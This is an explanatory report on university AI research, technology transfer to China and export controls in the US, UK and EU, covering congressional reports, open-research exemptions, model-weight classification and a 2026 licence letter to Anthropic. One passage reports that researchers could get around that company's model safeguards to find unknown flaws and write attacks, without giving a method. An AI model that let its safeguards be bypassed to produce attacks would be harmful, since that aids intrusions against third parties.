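An official considering any one step alone might have thought it minor. By the end, a good part of a laboratory had moved, including people who already knew how to work together. The committee also found at least seven recent papers by the institute's researchers that acknowledged money from US defence research agencies, because the researchers were still writing with former colleagues in America. UCLA says the professor has had no outside research funding through the university since November 2020.

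The US benefited from the professor's work for most of the period, although the committee calls this a loss to the US. The professor ran a UCLA research centre for ten years and trained students there, some of whom presumably stayed in the US. It is also unclear how much of the Beijing institute's work is American in origin. The institute's approach, which it calls "small data, big task", draws on neuroscience and differs from the large-scale training that leading US companies favour.

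Governments have few ways to intervene once a researcher leaves. A draft amendment to Congress's 2026 defence bill would have required universities to track some Pentagon-funded researchers after they left and report any later work for designated foreign organisations. The final law did not include it, according to Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026).

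### What the House investigators counted

The case studies appear alongside much larger numbers, which politicians and journalists quote more often. For *CCP on the Quad*, the committee's staff searched for papers from 2014 to 2024 that acknowledged US Defense Department funding and had at least one author at a Chinese institution. They found 8,829, and another 185 that acknowledged money from US intelligence agencies. More than 2,000 of the defence-funded papers had authors from what the committee calls China's defence research and industrial base.

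The staff put 695 of the defence-funded papers, about 8%, under AI and autonomy. The largest groups were advanced materials (2,194) and biology and biotechnology (1,759).

The committee sorted the papers into sixteen categories of "strategic technologies". The category counts add up to 8,829, the total number of papers, so it counted every paper as strategic, including those on biology and renewable energy. Its conclusion that the "vast majority" concern dual-use, critical or emerging technologies therefore follows from the labels, whatever the papers contain. Staff examined only a small sample for military uses, and found papers on explosives, radar and coordinated drones.

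The figure for defence links also depends on definitions. The committee found such links in roughly a quarter of the papers it counted. A study by the US Navy's criminal investigators, which the committee cites, found them in around half of about 5,000 papers from 2019 to 2024. The committee's definition of the defence base includes Tsinghua and Peking universities because a defence agency helps to supervise them, although they are also two of China's main centres of civilian research.

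A deeper objection is that a joint paper does not show that capability moved. The US grant may have paid only for the American author's part, and the Chinese author may have contributed the main idea. Anyone can also read the paper once it is published. The committee anticipates this last point, arguing that China gains the practical knowledge that comes from working on a project and never reaches the published version.

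The argument is sound within limits, and the Apertus engineers' trouble with faulty drivers is a good example of such knowledge. But a count of papers can't measure that knowledge. The 695 AI papers show, at most, how many opportunities there were for it to pass in either direction. The committee tries to trace it further only in its six case studies, one of which is mainly about AI. It chose them as illustrations, so they can't show how common such transfers are.

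The second major report, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Joint Institutes, Divided Loyalties* (2025), counts partnerships. Committee staff judged 21 joint institutes to be the highest risk and opened inquiries into nine. Eight of those nine institutes closed, and the inquiry into the last, Duke University's campus in Kunshan, remained open. Using public sources, the staff also found nearly 150 partnerships with Chinese institutions linked to the military or the defence industry. Fourteen American universities that still had joint institutes had reported about $680 million in gifts and contracts from China, though the committee says some of this may be unrelated to the institutes.

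The committee published details of more than 50 of the partnerships, with up to six risk indicators for each. All six concern the Chinese partner, for example whether it hosts defence laboratories or has a licence for classified research, rather than what the partnership teaches. The list therefore includes joint degrees in accounting, nursing and English alongside software engineering and big data. No degree on it has AI in its title. The list is useful for finding partners that need a closer look, but not for counting technology transfers.

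The series continued with the House Select Committee on China's *New Investigative Report Uncovers Billions in Taxpayer Money* (2025), a statement from the same committee under a shorter name. It reports that Pentagon-funded projects with Chinese partners produced more than 1,400 papers, about 800 of which involved Chinese defence organisations. The statement's figure of $2.5 billion is the funding behind the work, not the value of anything China received. In August 2026 the committee published an investigation of Harvard, which it announced in *Select Committee Investigation* (2026).

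Democrats on the committee did not sign the 2024 report. Their staff told The New York Times that nobody supported collaborations that harmed national security, but that ending all collaboration would not serve American interests either. Abigail Coplin, a sociologist at Vassar College, made a similar point to the Associated Press, saying she wanted more discussion of "what is not an issue of national security" (Tang, 2024, *US-China research has given Beijing's military technology a boost, House GOP says*). The paper counts are little help with that, because every paper in them is initially treated as a suspected loss.

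### Ranking the routes by evidence

Strong evidence of a transfer would show that a particular item or person reached the recipient, that the recipient used the item or the person's knowledge, and that the recipient could not easily have got it elsewhere. The cases above often establish the first, sometimes the second, and hardly ever the third.

| Rank | Route | Best evidence | What remains uncertain |
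|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open release | Expert testimony that Stable Diffusion used the group's published design and code | How many others used it, and for what |
| 2 | Recruitment | The UCLA professor's posts in China, and the team members who followed | Which methods they took, and how much these mattered |
| 3 | Spinout, sale or relocation | DNNresearch's sale; Dark Matter AI's move; Berxel's patents | How much of the companies' later work came from the university |
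| 4 | Joint institute | Budgets, board seats and teaching records in Shenzhen | Whether any specific AI capability moved |
| 5 | Sponsored research | The Tongfang agreement and its intellectual property clause | What the money produced |
| 6 | Confidential licence | The Visbody contract | What Visbody received, and whether any of it came from Berkeley |
| 7 | Consultancy | The Arlington professor's courses in China | Whether they went beyond published material |

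The ranking describes these cases and does not measure how dangerous each route is. Open releases, patents and career moves happen in public, whereas consultancies and licences are private contracts, so the routes at the bottom may transfer far more than outsiders can see. Most of the cases also come from an investigation that looked only at China and only at American universities, so the order is not a reliable guide to the risks facing a British or German university.

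The order is more useful for deciding where to ask questions. Before an open release, the researchers can establish nearly everything from their own files. For a consultancy, the university has to ask the professor what the client wants to know, because it probably isn't written down.

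## Testing whether the work is exempt as open research

Export controls do not apply to some kinds of open research, and an officer who can show that a project qualifies may have little more to check. The exemptions have similar names in the US, the UK and the EU but differ in scope. An American researcher who honestly plans to publish is usually exempt from the start, while a British or European researcher may need a government licence to send a foreign journal a draft containing technology on a control list.

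An American officer asks about openness first, because exempt material is outside the US dual-use regulations altogether. In the UK and the EU, the exemptions mainly release items that would otherwise need a licence because they are on the control list. Many research projects involve nothing on that list, so a UK or EU officer can often save time by checking it first.

### The US exclusion

The American policy dates from the Cold War. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel studied how US technology was reaching the Soviet Union. It found that the flow was significant but that universities and open publication played only a minor part. The Reagan administration drew on that finding in its 1985 directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, better known as NSDD-189. The directive states that "to the maximum extent possible, the products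 of fundamental research remain unrestricted". If the government needs to control federally funded university research, it is supposed to do so by classifying the work, and agencies should decide whether to classify it before they award the grant.

The directive is still in force, but it allows other restrictions where "applicable U.S. Statutes" provide for them. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, argued soon afterwards that the text and its cover memorandum left the administration a loophole. Export control law is itself statutory, so a university cannot rely on the directive alone. It needs to meet the tests in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, the opening part of the dual-use regulations that this Commerce Department agency administers. An officer can apply them in this order:

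1. Is the material already public? Section 734.7 treats unclassified technology or software as published once it is available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website is enough. Sending a draft to co-authors, journal reviewers or conference organisers also counts, if the researchers mean to make it public once it is accepted.
2. If not, did it come from fundamental research? Section 734.8 exempts technology or software that comes out of such research, provided that it "is intended to be published". The results must be of a kind that researchers ordinarily publish, and the researchers must not have accepted restrictions "for proprietary or national security reasons".
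3. If neither applies, is it teaching or patent material? Whatever a professor teaches in a catalogue course is exempt, and so is anything in a published patent application.

The 1985 definition of "fundamental research" covers "basic and applied research", so the memory-saving training method from the earlier example could qualify even though it solves a practical problem. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, research intended for publication counts whether or not a journal accepts it.

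The exclusion covers the results of open research, but not all of the information used to produce them. If a company lends a university its confidential model weights for an interpretability study, the study's openness does not make the weights exempt. The exclusion also does not cover equipment. An American who helps a foreign nuclear or missile programme can break the regulations even when the information involved is exempt, because the regulations also restrict certain activities by US citizens and residents.

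A transfer that fails all three tests may still not need a licence. In the Singapore deal, the university had decided not to publish the code, so the exclusion did not apply, but the code needed no export licence.

### What ends the exclusion

Most problems start with a contract. A sponsor's right to refuse permission to publish is a restriction, and any results the sponsor can hold back are no longer exempt. Reviewing the draft only to find the sponsor's own confidential information does not count as a restriction. The regulation also allows a temporary delay to protect patent rights but doesn't limit its length, so a contract should state a short period and let the researchers publish when it ends.

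| What the university or researcher agrees to | Effect on the US exclusion |
|---|---|
| The sponsor can veto publication | Ends it for the results affected |
| The sponsor can check drafts, but only for confidential information it supplied | None |
| Publication waits briefly for a patent filing | None |
| Only US citizens may join the team | Usually ends it |
| The professor privately promises the sponsor secrecy | Ends it for the results affected |
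| The contract reminds everyone to obey export law | None |

Berkeley Lab, a US government research laboratory, tells its staff that work qualifies for the exclusion only if they have accepted no citizenship limits on the team. The regulation is less strict for research that the US government pays for. If the government restricts who may take part, the results can still qualify, provided that the researchers have met all of its security conditions and are free to publish. Until an officer has confirmed both points, it is safer to treat the work as controlled.

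A professor's own secrecy agreement can matter even if the university's contract guarantees publication, because the test is whether "the researchers" have accepted restrictions. Such an agreement is harder to find than a restriction in the university's contract, since the professor may have signed it as a consultant and never shown it to the university. Once the agreement is signed, explaining the technology to a foreign doctoral student in the same laboratory could be a deemed export if the technology is on a control list.

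A university can also end the exclusion by its own choice. If the technology transfer office persuades researchers to keep their training code secret so that the office can sell a licence, the code becomes subject to the regulations as soon as the researchers decide to do so, although the published paper about it does not. If a restriction expires or the sponsor lifts it, the results can qualify for the exclusion again.

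### The narrower British and EU exemptions

British and EU law exempt "basic scientific research", which they define in almost the same words. *The Export Control Order 2008*, the main British regulation, describes it as theoretical or experimental work done "principally to acquire new knowledge" of basic principles or observable facts. The work must not be "primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". A mathematical study of why large networks learn would probably qualify, but a method for halving the memory used in training probably would not, because it has a practical aim.

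The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2021/1700* (2021) uses technology readiness levels, a nine-point scale NASA devised to describe how close an invention is to use, to help decide what counts as basic research. The Commission generally accepts results from levels 1 and 2, calls for case-by-case judgement at levels 3 and 4, and excludes anything higher. Since level 4 means a technology that works in the laboratory, a trained model that performs its task well will often be at or past the limit. Company funding is another warning sign, especially if the sponsor can review papers or ask for exclusive use of the results, though unconditional funding need not rule out the exemption.

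The British government's guidance is stricter than the law it explains. The Export Control Joint Unit's *Export controls applying to academic research* says basic research must be "solely" to add to human knowledge, where the Order says "principally". The unit suggests that research at technology readiness levels 1 to 3 is more likely to qualify. But the University of Manchester's *What can be exempt from export controls?*, an undated notice to staff, reports that the government is no longer satisfied with the interpretation based on low readiness levels and that talks with universities continue. A British officer should therefore not rely on a readiness level alone. The exemption also does not apply where there are concerns about the end user, the intended use or the destination.

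Software is a particular difficulty for AI groups. The general notes in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), which sets out the EU control list, exempt technology, but not software, that comes from basic research. Listed software is exempt only if it is in the public domain or meets another exception, such as one for ordinary retail products. A group could therefore be free to explain a discovery to a colleague in Boston but need a licence to send the unpublished program behind it, if the program is listed.

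In the Commission's view, the public domain exemption covers only software or technology that is already public, so "the act of releasing without an authorization could be a violation". It gives the example of a researcher whose article for an American journal contains controlled technology for signal analysers. The EU has a general authorisation for exports of this technology to the US, but the researcher can't use it because the article will be available worldwide. The researcher has to cut the controlled passages, restrict access to them, or ask the national authority for a licence.

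Britain took the same position on peer review in guidance updated on 2 August 2024, according to the trade publication WorldECR (2024). Controlled research sent abroad for review needs a licence until it is published, unless another exemption applies. British law is looser than American law in that it has no deemed exports, so a professor in Leeds can show controlled technology to a foreign student there without an export licence, as long as nothing leaves the country.

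| Question | US | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can applied research qualify? | Yes | Not as basic research | Not as basic research |
| Is unpublished research software exempt? | Yes, if it meets the fundamental research test | No, if listed | No, if listed |
| Is a plan to publish enough? | Yes, for fundamental research | No | No |
| Can a download page require registration? | Yes, if anyone may register | Imperial College London's guidance treats the material as not public | Yes, if anyone may register |

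EU governments do not apply the basic research exemption consistently. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, expects the exemption to become harder to apply as European governments fund research intended from the outset for both civilian and military use. Work at level 1 or 2 might then already have a military purpose. In May 2026 LERU, a group of leading European research universities, asked the European Commission to explain urgently what it means by research with dual-use potential, according to era.gv.at (2026). The Commission is now evaluating the whole Dual-Use Regulation (European Commission, 2026). AEB's *Check your material master* describes an updated control list that the Commission published on 19 November. Officers should check the current notes before relying on an older copy.

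### Why public weights escape and private ones don't

Suppose a US university trains a model that designs proteins. If the researchers post the model's weights on a public site, under a licence that lets anyone pass them on, the weights count as published, and a foreign weapons laboratory can download them without an export licence. If the researchers instead send the weights to one hospital in Canada under a confidentiality agreement, the weights remain subject to the export regulations. The officer must then classify them and check the recipient, though the transfer may well need no licence.

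The exemption makes sense for scientific papers. A government gains little by requiring a licence for information that anyone can read, and publication lets other scientists check the work and build defences against its misuse. Readers also need skill, data and computing power to use what a paper describes. Using model weights takes much less of all three because the training is finished, and nobody can recall weights once they are published. Yet under the exemption, publishing weights to everyone gets less official review than sharing them with one partner, so a university that cannot get a licence for that partner has an incentive to publish them.

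The US government has already made exceptions for two other kinds of file that can be used directly as well as read. Some encryption software remains controlled after publication, as do computer files for making a firearm if they are "ready for insertion" into a machine tool or 3D printer. Model weights that come with working code are ready to use in much the same way. The government could write a similar exception for models with a specified dangerous ability, but the text in force in August 2026 did not mention weights.

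Under the EU and British approach, releasing listed technology or software can itself require a licence. This closes part of the gap, but only if the weights are classified as listed items.

A university that tries to release weights cautiously may take on more legal duties than one that simply posts them. The European Commission does not regard material as public if someone must approve each recipient, so a group that vets applicants individually to keep a risky model away from criminals loses the exemption. The Commission's guidance allows a registration form that accepts everyone, but Imperial College London tells its researchers that material is not in the public domain if people must register for it. The Apertus team makes people accept a policy before downloading its newer model. A British university would need advice before doing the same with listed software.

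For most university models, the practical stakes are low. An adapter that improves an open-weight model's answers about medieval law doesn't help anyone build a weapon. The rule works poorly in the rare case where the university's own training adds a dangerous ability. In the US, if the work is unclassified and no funder objects, the main check on releasing such a model is the university's own judgement.

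### Attempts to narrow the exemption

The American definition of fundamental research, in section 734.8, has kept its June 2016 wording through the recent dispute over Chinese partnerships and was still in force in August 2026. Congress and the funding agencies have focused instead on whom researchers may work with.

The most sweeping proposal is the *Protecting American Research and Talent Act*, which U.S. Senator Tom Cotton and three other Republicans introduced in September 2025. It would ban federal grants and contracts for fundamental research "in collaboration with a covered entity", without changing the export rules. Covered entities include foreign institutions on a Pentagon list, Chinese military companies, and every university in China's "Double First-Class" programme for elite institutions. They also include any foreign person with a degree from a covered university. Read literally,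 this definition would include a German researcher who took a master's degree at Tsinghua ten years ago.

An agency could waive the ban for an individual grant on national security grounds, but only at universities where less than 15% of students come from abroad. Students from "countries of concern", which include China, would also have to make up less than 5% of the international students, not counting members of persecuted groups. A university that failed either test could not get a waiver, even for a harmless project.

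The American Institute of Physics page *Protecting American Research and Talent Act of 2025* lists six co-sponsors for the bill, all Republicans. The bill has made little visible progress. *Protecting American Research and Talent Act*, a page on the unofficial bill tracker PolicySoup, still listed the Senate version as in committee in September 2026 and the House version as in committee in July. Both versions will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes them first.

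The failed amendment to the 2026 defence bill would have made universities track former researchers who had done Pentagon-funded research relating to items under dual-use controls. According to Mayer Brown, universities would have reported to the Commerce Department, and the researchers themselves would have had to report for a set period. The final Act contains neither requirement.

Funding agencies have gone further without new legislation. On 8 July 2026 the US National Science Foundation announced that it would bar the researchers it funds from working with organisations on the government's restricted-party lists. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US-funded researchers barred from working with blacklisted Chinese entities from 2027* that the agency plans to apply the ban in the 2027 financial year, which began in October. Quaggin (2026) reports in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects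 with flagged Chinese institutions* that the agency has until now considered such partnerships case by case, and that the new ban also covers the listed organisations' employees.

The Pentagon has widened its own research blacklist beyond institutions with military links. In July it added Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong, two of China's leading civilian universities, as Frontado (2026) describes in *Pentagon expands blacklist to include China’s top civilian universities*. The Pentagon also ordered 30 American universities to review their foreign ties or risk losing federal money. Peck (2026) reports in *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* that some have since cut ties. A university can therefore lose its grant over a joint AI paper even if the paper is exempt from export controls.

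### The evidence for openness and for limits

The best evidence on the harm done by restrictions comes from the China Initiative, a US Justice Department programme that ran from 2018 to 2022. It aimed to stop economic espionage, but many of its academic cases concerned undisclosed ties to China. In a study published in 2023, Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin with tenured or tenure-track posts at US universities and found that 72% did not feel safe as researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. The team also traced scientists' addresses across millions of papers and found a steady rise in moves from the US back to China.

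These results are worrying, but they don't show how many people the programme drove away. Thinking about leaving is much more common than leaving, and frightened scientists may have been more likely to answer the survey. Chinese universities were also improving and recruiting hard during the same years. Above all, the researchers feared being investigated, not having to apply for an export licence, so the study is better evidence against treating scientists as suspects than against narrowing the exemption.

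Licensing also has drawbacks. *The EU Research Security Initiative* (Héau, 2025) reports that European authorities take from several days to several months to decide on an application or answer a query. A delay of months could leave an AI result out of date. Licensing could also affect a lot of work, since 70% of Swedish scientific publications in 2021 had at least one co-author based abroad. Only a small part of that research would involve listed technology, but somebody would have to check which part. Héau also finds that awareness of security risks remains low among AI researchers, so a stricter rule might catch people who made honest mistakes before it caught those who pose a real danger.

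On the other side, Congressman Barr, who supports the Protecting American Research and Talent Act, argues in a press release from Senator Cotton's office that China and other adversaries repeatedly use "sophisticated schemes" to steal American research. Theft is a real problem, but it is a weak argument for narrowing this exemption, because people who steal research don't rely on the exemption. Open partnerships with military institutions are more relevant. Mayer Brown describes a House investigation of a Stanford professor who also held a post at a Chinese research centre on the Entity List. About 58 of the professor's papers acknowledged support from the US Department of Energy, and 31 of those were with that centre. The case concerns physics, not AI, and the count shows close cooperation but not what China learned from it.

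Some evidence also points to deliberate searching. Axelrod told the university lawyers in 2022 that the Pentagon had been recording unsolicited foreign requests for information sent to its university research centres and comparing them with known gaps in rival countries' military technology. Axelrod called the early results concerning but gave no figures, so outsiders can't judge how often the requests matched a gap or how often a researcher answered.

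The case for banning joint work depends largely on the House committee's claim that a partner gains practical knowledge that never reaches the published paper. If the claim is wrong, a ban would deprive the US of good collaborators and deny China very little. Nobody has measured how much of this knowledge partners gain in AI. The evidence supports refusing particular partners with known weapons work, but it is much weaker for the Senate bill's rule against anyone with a degree from a long list of universities. Even under that rule, the American researchers could publish the same results alone, and anyone in China could read them.

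## Classifying AI models and methods under export controls

When no open-research exemption applies, the officer has to classify the item by finding the control list entry that covers it or establishing that none does. Suppose the company in Singapore wants two things that a university has not published. One is a language model with 70 billion parameters, which a group trained to find security flaws in software. The other is the method for halving the memory used in training.

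None of the three systems lists AI models or training methods as such. The method therefore needs no licence unless there is a concern about the recipient or the use. The model is harder to classify because it may be on all three lists as a hacking tool. Classification can also affect investment, since foreign investors in a US spinout may have to notify CFIUS if the company has listed technology.

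### What the lists cover

The dual-use lists of the US, the UK and the EU are similar because much of each comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 countries agree on which arms and dual-use items to control. Each entry has a code. In 4D004, for example, 4 is the category for computers and D means software. An E in place of the D would mean technology, which here is the information needed to develop, produce or use an item.

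Model weights do not fit these definitions well. The lists define software as one or more programs, and a program as a sequence of instructions for a computer, but weights are numbers that do nothing until inference code uses them. They are not obviously technology either, unless someone needs them to develop, produce or use another item. The US definition of technology includes the word "models", but Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) traces that wording back to at least 1996, long before today's AI models. The cautious course is to classify the weights and the code that runs them as one working program.

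Entry 4A004 includes "neural computers", meaning hardware that can adjust the connections between its own components, so it doesn't cover a neural network running on ordinary chips.

The most relevant entry for the flaw-finding model is 4D004, which covers software specially designed or modified to generate, control or deliver "intrusion software". Intrusion software gets past a computer's defences to take data or change how the machine runs. A model that only reports flaws does not generate intrusion software, but it may fall under 4D004 if the group also trained it to write working attacks. A general-purpose model that writes equally good attacks would probably not be covered, because nobody specially designed it for that purpose. The related entry 4E001 covers technology for developing intrusion software, but exempts reporting flaws to people who can fix them.

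The memory-saving method is not on any control list. Information counts as listed technology only if it is "required" for a listed item, meaning that it is peculiarly responsible for the item reaching the controlled performance or function. The method helps people train language models, which are not listed. A method for designing advanced AI chips could be listed because the chips are, and so could a method for processing sonar signals or guiding missiles. An officer should therefore look up what a method is for, as well as searching the lists for "machine learning". The officer should first check the separate military list, which covers software made specifically for a weapon.

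In January 2020 the US placed export controls on software for training neural networks to pick out objects in satellite images, using a temporary category known as 0Y521. The entry described what the software had to do and set no threshold for training compute. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could use the same category for dangerous AI models once it has decided which technical features to control.

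### Entry 4E091

The US also briefly had an export control entry for model weights themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created entry 4E091 in the last week of the Biden administration. It covered the weights of models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, unless the developer had published them. It also excluded closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, so its reach would have shrunk as open models improved.

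Commerce chose weights because they are the hardest part of a model to rebuild. The design and supporting code are often public, and when they are not, a rival can work them out, which may be much easier than training new weights. A thief can also copy weights and send them anywhere in the world instantly. Commerce left out open weights, following the Bureau's general practice of not controlling published material.

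The rule required a licence for every destination but made an exception for companies based in 18 allied countries and territories, including the UK, Germany and Japan but not Singapore or Switzerland. People abroad could still use the models through apps and APIs, which let one program query another, because the rule placed no new restrictions on such access.

Neither of the university's items would have needed a licence under 4E091. If the group trained the flaw-finding model on 15 trillion tokens, it used about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, a sixteenth of the 10²⁶ threshold. The memory-saving method was outside the entry because it is not a set of weights.

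### How the entry was withdrawn, and what came next

Exporters were due to start complying on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, and Commerce never enforced it. But the rule's text remained in the regulations, so 4E091 stayed on the list for another 18 months. On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect and formally rescinded the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that this removed 4E091, so officers can disregard the entry in older copies of the list.

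No published rule on weights or on access to models had replaced it by early December 2026. The November rule deals with chips and with computing power that customers use remotely. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency explains that it wants to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips. (Under an executive order, the rule writes "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where earlier ones had "AI", which is worth knowing before searching the text.)

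The new rule could still affect a university that hosts a large computer. It requires a licence for advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go into a data centre that gives a "significant" amount of computing power to entities headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under US arms embargoes. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 scores nearly 16,000, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold. The rule also applies when a data centre changes how it uses chips it already has. A British university that runs a national supercomputer on American chips should therefore check where a company is based before giving it a large share of the machine.

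The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips, and related software and technology, to Singapore. The memory-saving method doesn't count as related technology, because it is for training models, not for designing or making the chips.

### The letter to Anthropic

Commerce can control a model without listing it, as it did on 12 June 2026 when it sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The letter covered the Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models and applied to every foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the US. According to press reports described by Mayer Brown, another US company had told officials that researchers could get around the safeguards and use the models to find unknown security flaws and write attacks.

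Anthropic could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it disabled both Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. On 26 June, Commerce exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that Commerce dropped the requirement for both models four days later, after a security review. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter as also ending the licence requirement for deemed exports.

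The legal basis was doubtful from the start. Commerce relied on its power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also relied on its power to require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual reason to worry about those services, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on that ground "without precedent".

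A bigger difficulty is whether using a model on someone else's computer counts as an export. The user gets answers from the model but never receives its weights or code. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had treated remote use of software as outside its controls if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was also considering a Remote Access Security Act to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought Commerce lacked that power.

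Commerce's best argument for treating remote access to a model as an export is that it allows distillation, in which a user copies the model's abilities. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the chance that a user could laboriously copy a model's abilities does not make access a transfer of the model.

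The critics have the better reading of the current regulations. But Commerce dropped the requirement a week after a customer sued, before the courts could settle the point, and it could send another letter at any time. Under the long-standing interpretation, a university needs no export licence to let foreign partners query a hosted model. It would still be wise for the university to be able to identify its users' nationality and location, because Anthropic could not, and a restriction on foreigners therefore led to a shutdown for everyone.

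### People, parties and uses under US law

EAR99 is the label for items that are subject to the US dual-use regulations but not on the control list, such as the memory-saving method. Exporters can send EAR99 items to most countries without a licence, so the remaining checks concern who will receive the item and what they will use it for.

Showing technology or source code to a foreign national in the US is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An Iranian-born researcher who is now a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian for this purpose, and permanent residents of the US do not count as foreign nationals. The university needs a licence only if it would need one to send the same item to that country. A Chinese doctoral student could normally work on the memory-saving method without a licence. If the flaw-finding model falls under 4D004,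 the student's access to its source code may require a licence, unless an exception for cybersecurity work applies.

It is less certain whether the deemed-export rule covers access to the weights. The rule does not apply to weights if they are like object code. But according to the Harvard Law Review, giving someone direct access to weights is probably a release of technology, and Commerce put 4E091 in the technology group. It is safer to treat weights as technology. Briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, so walking past a screen of numbers probably does not count as one.

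**Restricted parties.** The Entity List names organisations that need a licence to receive some or all items subject to the regulations. For many of them, including Tianjin University, the requirement extends to EAR99 items. A US university would therefore need a licence to email these organisations the unpublished memory-saving code, even for free, but not once it had published the code. A free US government search tool covers this list and several others.

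Checking whether the recipient is on a restricted-party list may not be enough. In September 2025, Commerce extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed companies, then suspended the extension for a year that November. An officer now has to check both who owns the recipient and whether that rule is in effect.

Catch-all controls require a licence for any item subject to the regulations if the exporter knows that it is for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, for certain missiles, or for military intelligence services in China, Russia and some other countries. "Knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability, so a university can't protect itself by not asking. The separate control on ordinary military users in China covers only a set of listed items. A university can therefore send an unlisted training method without a licence to a Chinese military user that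 isn't on a restricted list, unless another control applies or Commerce has told the university by letter that it needs one.

### The British lists

Of the UK's strategic export control lists, an AI group is most likely to need the military list, in Schedule 2 to the Export Control Order 2008, and the dual-use list, in Annex I to a 2009 EU regulation that the UK kept after Brexit. The UK also has a national list of extra items, including some quantum and chip technologies. As in the US, the university's method is unlisted, and its model is unlisted unless it meets the description in 4D004.

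*Notice to exporters 2026/24* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026), published on 23 October, describes government proposals to update the military and dual-use lists to match international agreements reached in 2025. The government expected the changes to take effect in early December, subject to approval by ministers and Parliament. The notice also mentions controls on semiconductor manufacturing equipment, advanced computing technologies and specialised materials.

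The notice does not mention AI models, weights or training methods. It lists "advanced computing technologies" alongside chip-making equipment, so the phrase most likely refers to hardware and the technology for it, though it could be broader. Because the notice is only a summary, an officer should classify against the wording of the regulations.

The UK government plans to revoke General Export Authorisation 001, which lets exporters send many listed items to a few friendly countries without applying each time. A newer general licence already serves this purpose in Great Britain, and registered users could keep using the old one until 1 April 2027. The EU version would still apply in Northern Ireland, so Queen's University Belfast would have to follow different rules from the University of Edinburgh.

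Sending a file abroad counts as an export, whatever the method. Emailing it, putting it in a shared folder that a partner opens abroad, or carrying it out of the country on a laptop can each require a licence if the file contains listed software or technology. A phone call abroad can also require one if the speaker describes the technology in enough detail to pass it on.

British law has no general rule on deemed exports, but it restricts sharing technology within the country in one narrow case. A person may need a licence to pass on technology, even face to face, if they know, or the government has told them, that it is for weapons of mass destruction outside the UK. Similar rules cover technical assistance, such as advice, training or repairs, to people abroad who are working on such weapons. These rules apply whether or not the technology is on a control list. Britain otherwise relies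 on the Academic Technology Approval Scheme, which vets many foreign researchers in sensitive subjects before they arrive.

The other main British catch-all covers military use in China and in countries under arms embargoes. Since 2022 the government has been able to tell an exporter that it needs a licence for an unlisted item that may be for those countries' armed forces, police or security services. If the memory-saving method were going to a laboratory that supplies the Chinese military, the officer should ask the Export Control Joint Unit before sending anything.

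### The EU's Annex I and catch-all articles

Article 3 of the EU's Dual-Use Regulation (2021/821) requires an authorisation to export anything listed in Annex I from the EU. The 2025 version of the annex added items including quantum technology and advanced chips, but no entry for AI weights or training methods. An officer should also check the November 2026 update. The classification of the flaw-finding model again depends on entry 4D004.

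A Dutch university that emails the model to a colleague in Germany does not normally need an authorisation, because most transfers within the EU are unrestricted. Emailing it to Singapore would be an export. The regulation also treats software as exported if someone outside the EU can open it online, even when the file stays on a server in Delft.

Four other articles can apply to items that are not listed or to help that involves no file:

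- **Article 4** covers unlisted items for weapons of mass destruction, and items for military use in countries under arms embargoes. The exporter needs an authorisation if the national authority says so. An exporter that already knows of such a use must tell the authority and wait for its decision.
- **Article 5** covers unlisted tools designed for covert surveillance, if they may be for internal repression or serious human rights abuses. It could apply to a model that identifies people in intercepted calls.
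- **Article 8** covers technical assistance connected with listed items for the military or weapons uses in Article 4. It can apply to help for a non-EU resident who is only visiting, which makes it the nearest thing in EU law to a deemed export.
- **Article 9** lets a member state control unlisted items for reasons of public security or human rights. Several states have used it to control emerging technologies before the EU listed them, so a French and an Italian university may get different answers about the same item.

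| System | Flaw-finding model | Memory-saving method | What could still require a licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | 4D004 if specially designed to generate intrusion software; otherwise EAR99 | EAR99 | Entity List, weapons or military intelligence use, or a letter from Commerce |
| UK | 4D004 on the same test; otherwise unlisted | Unlisted | Weapons use, or notice from the government about military or police use |
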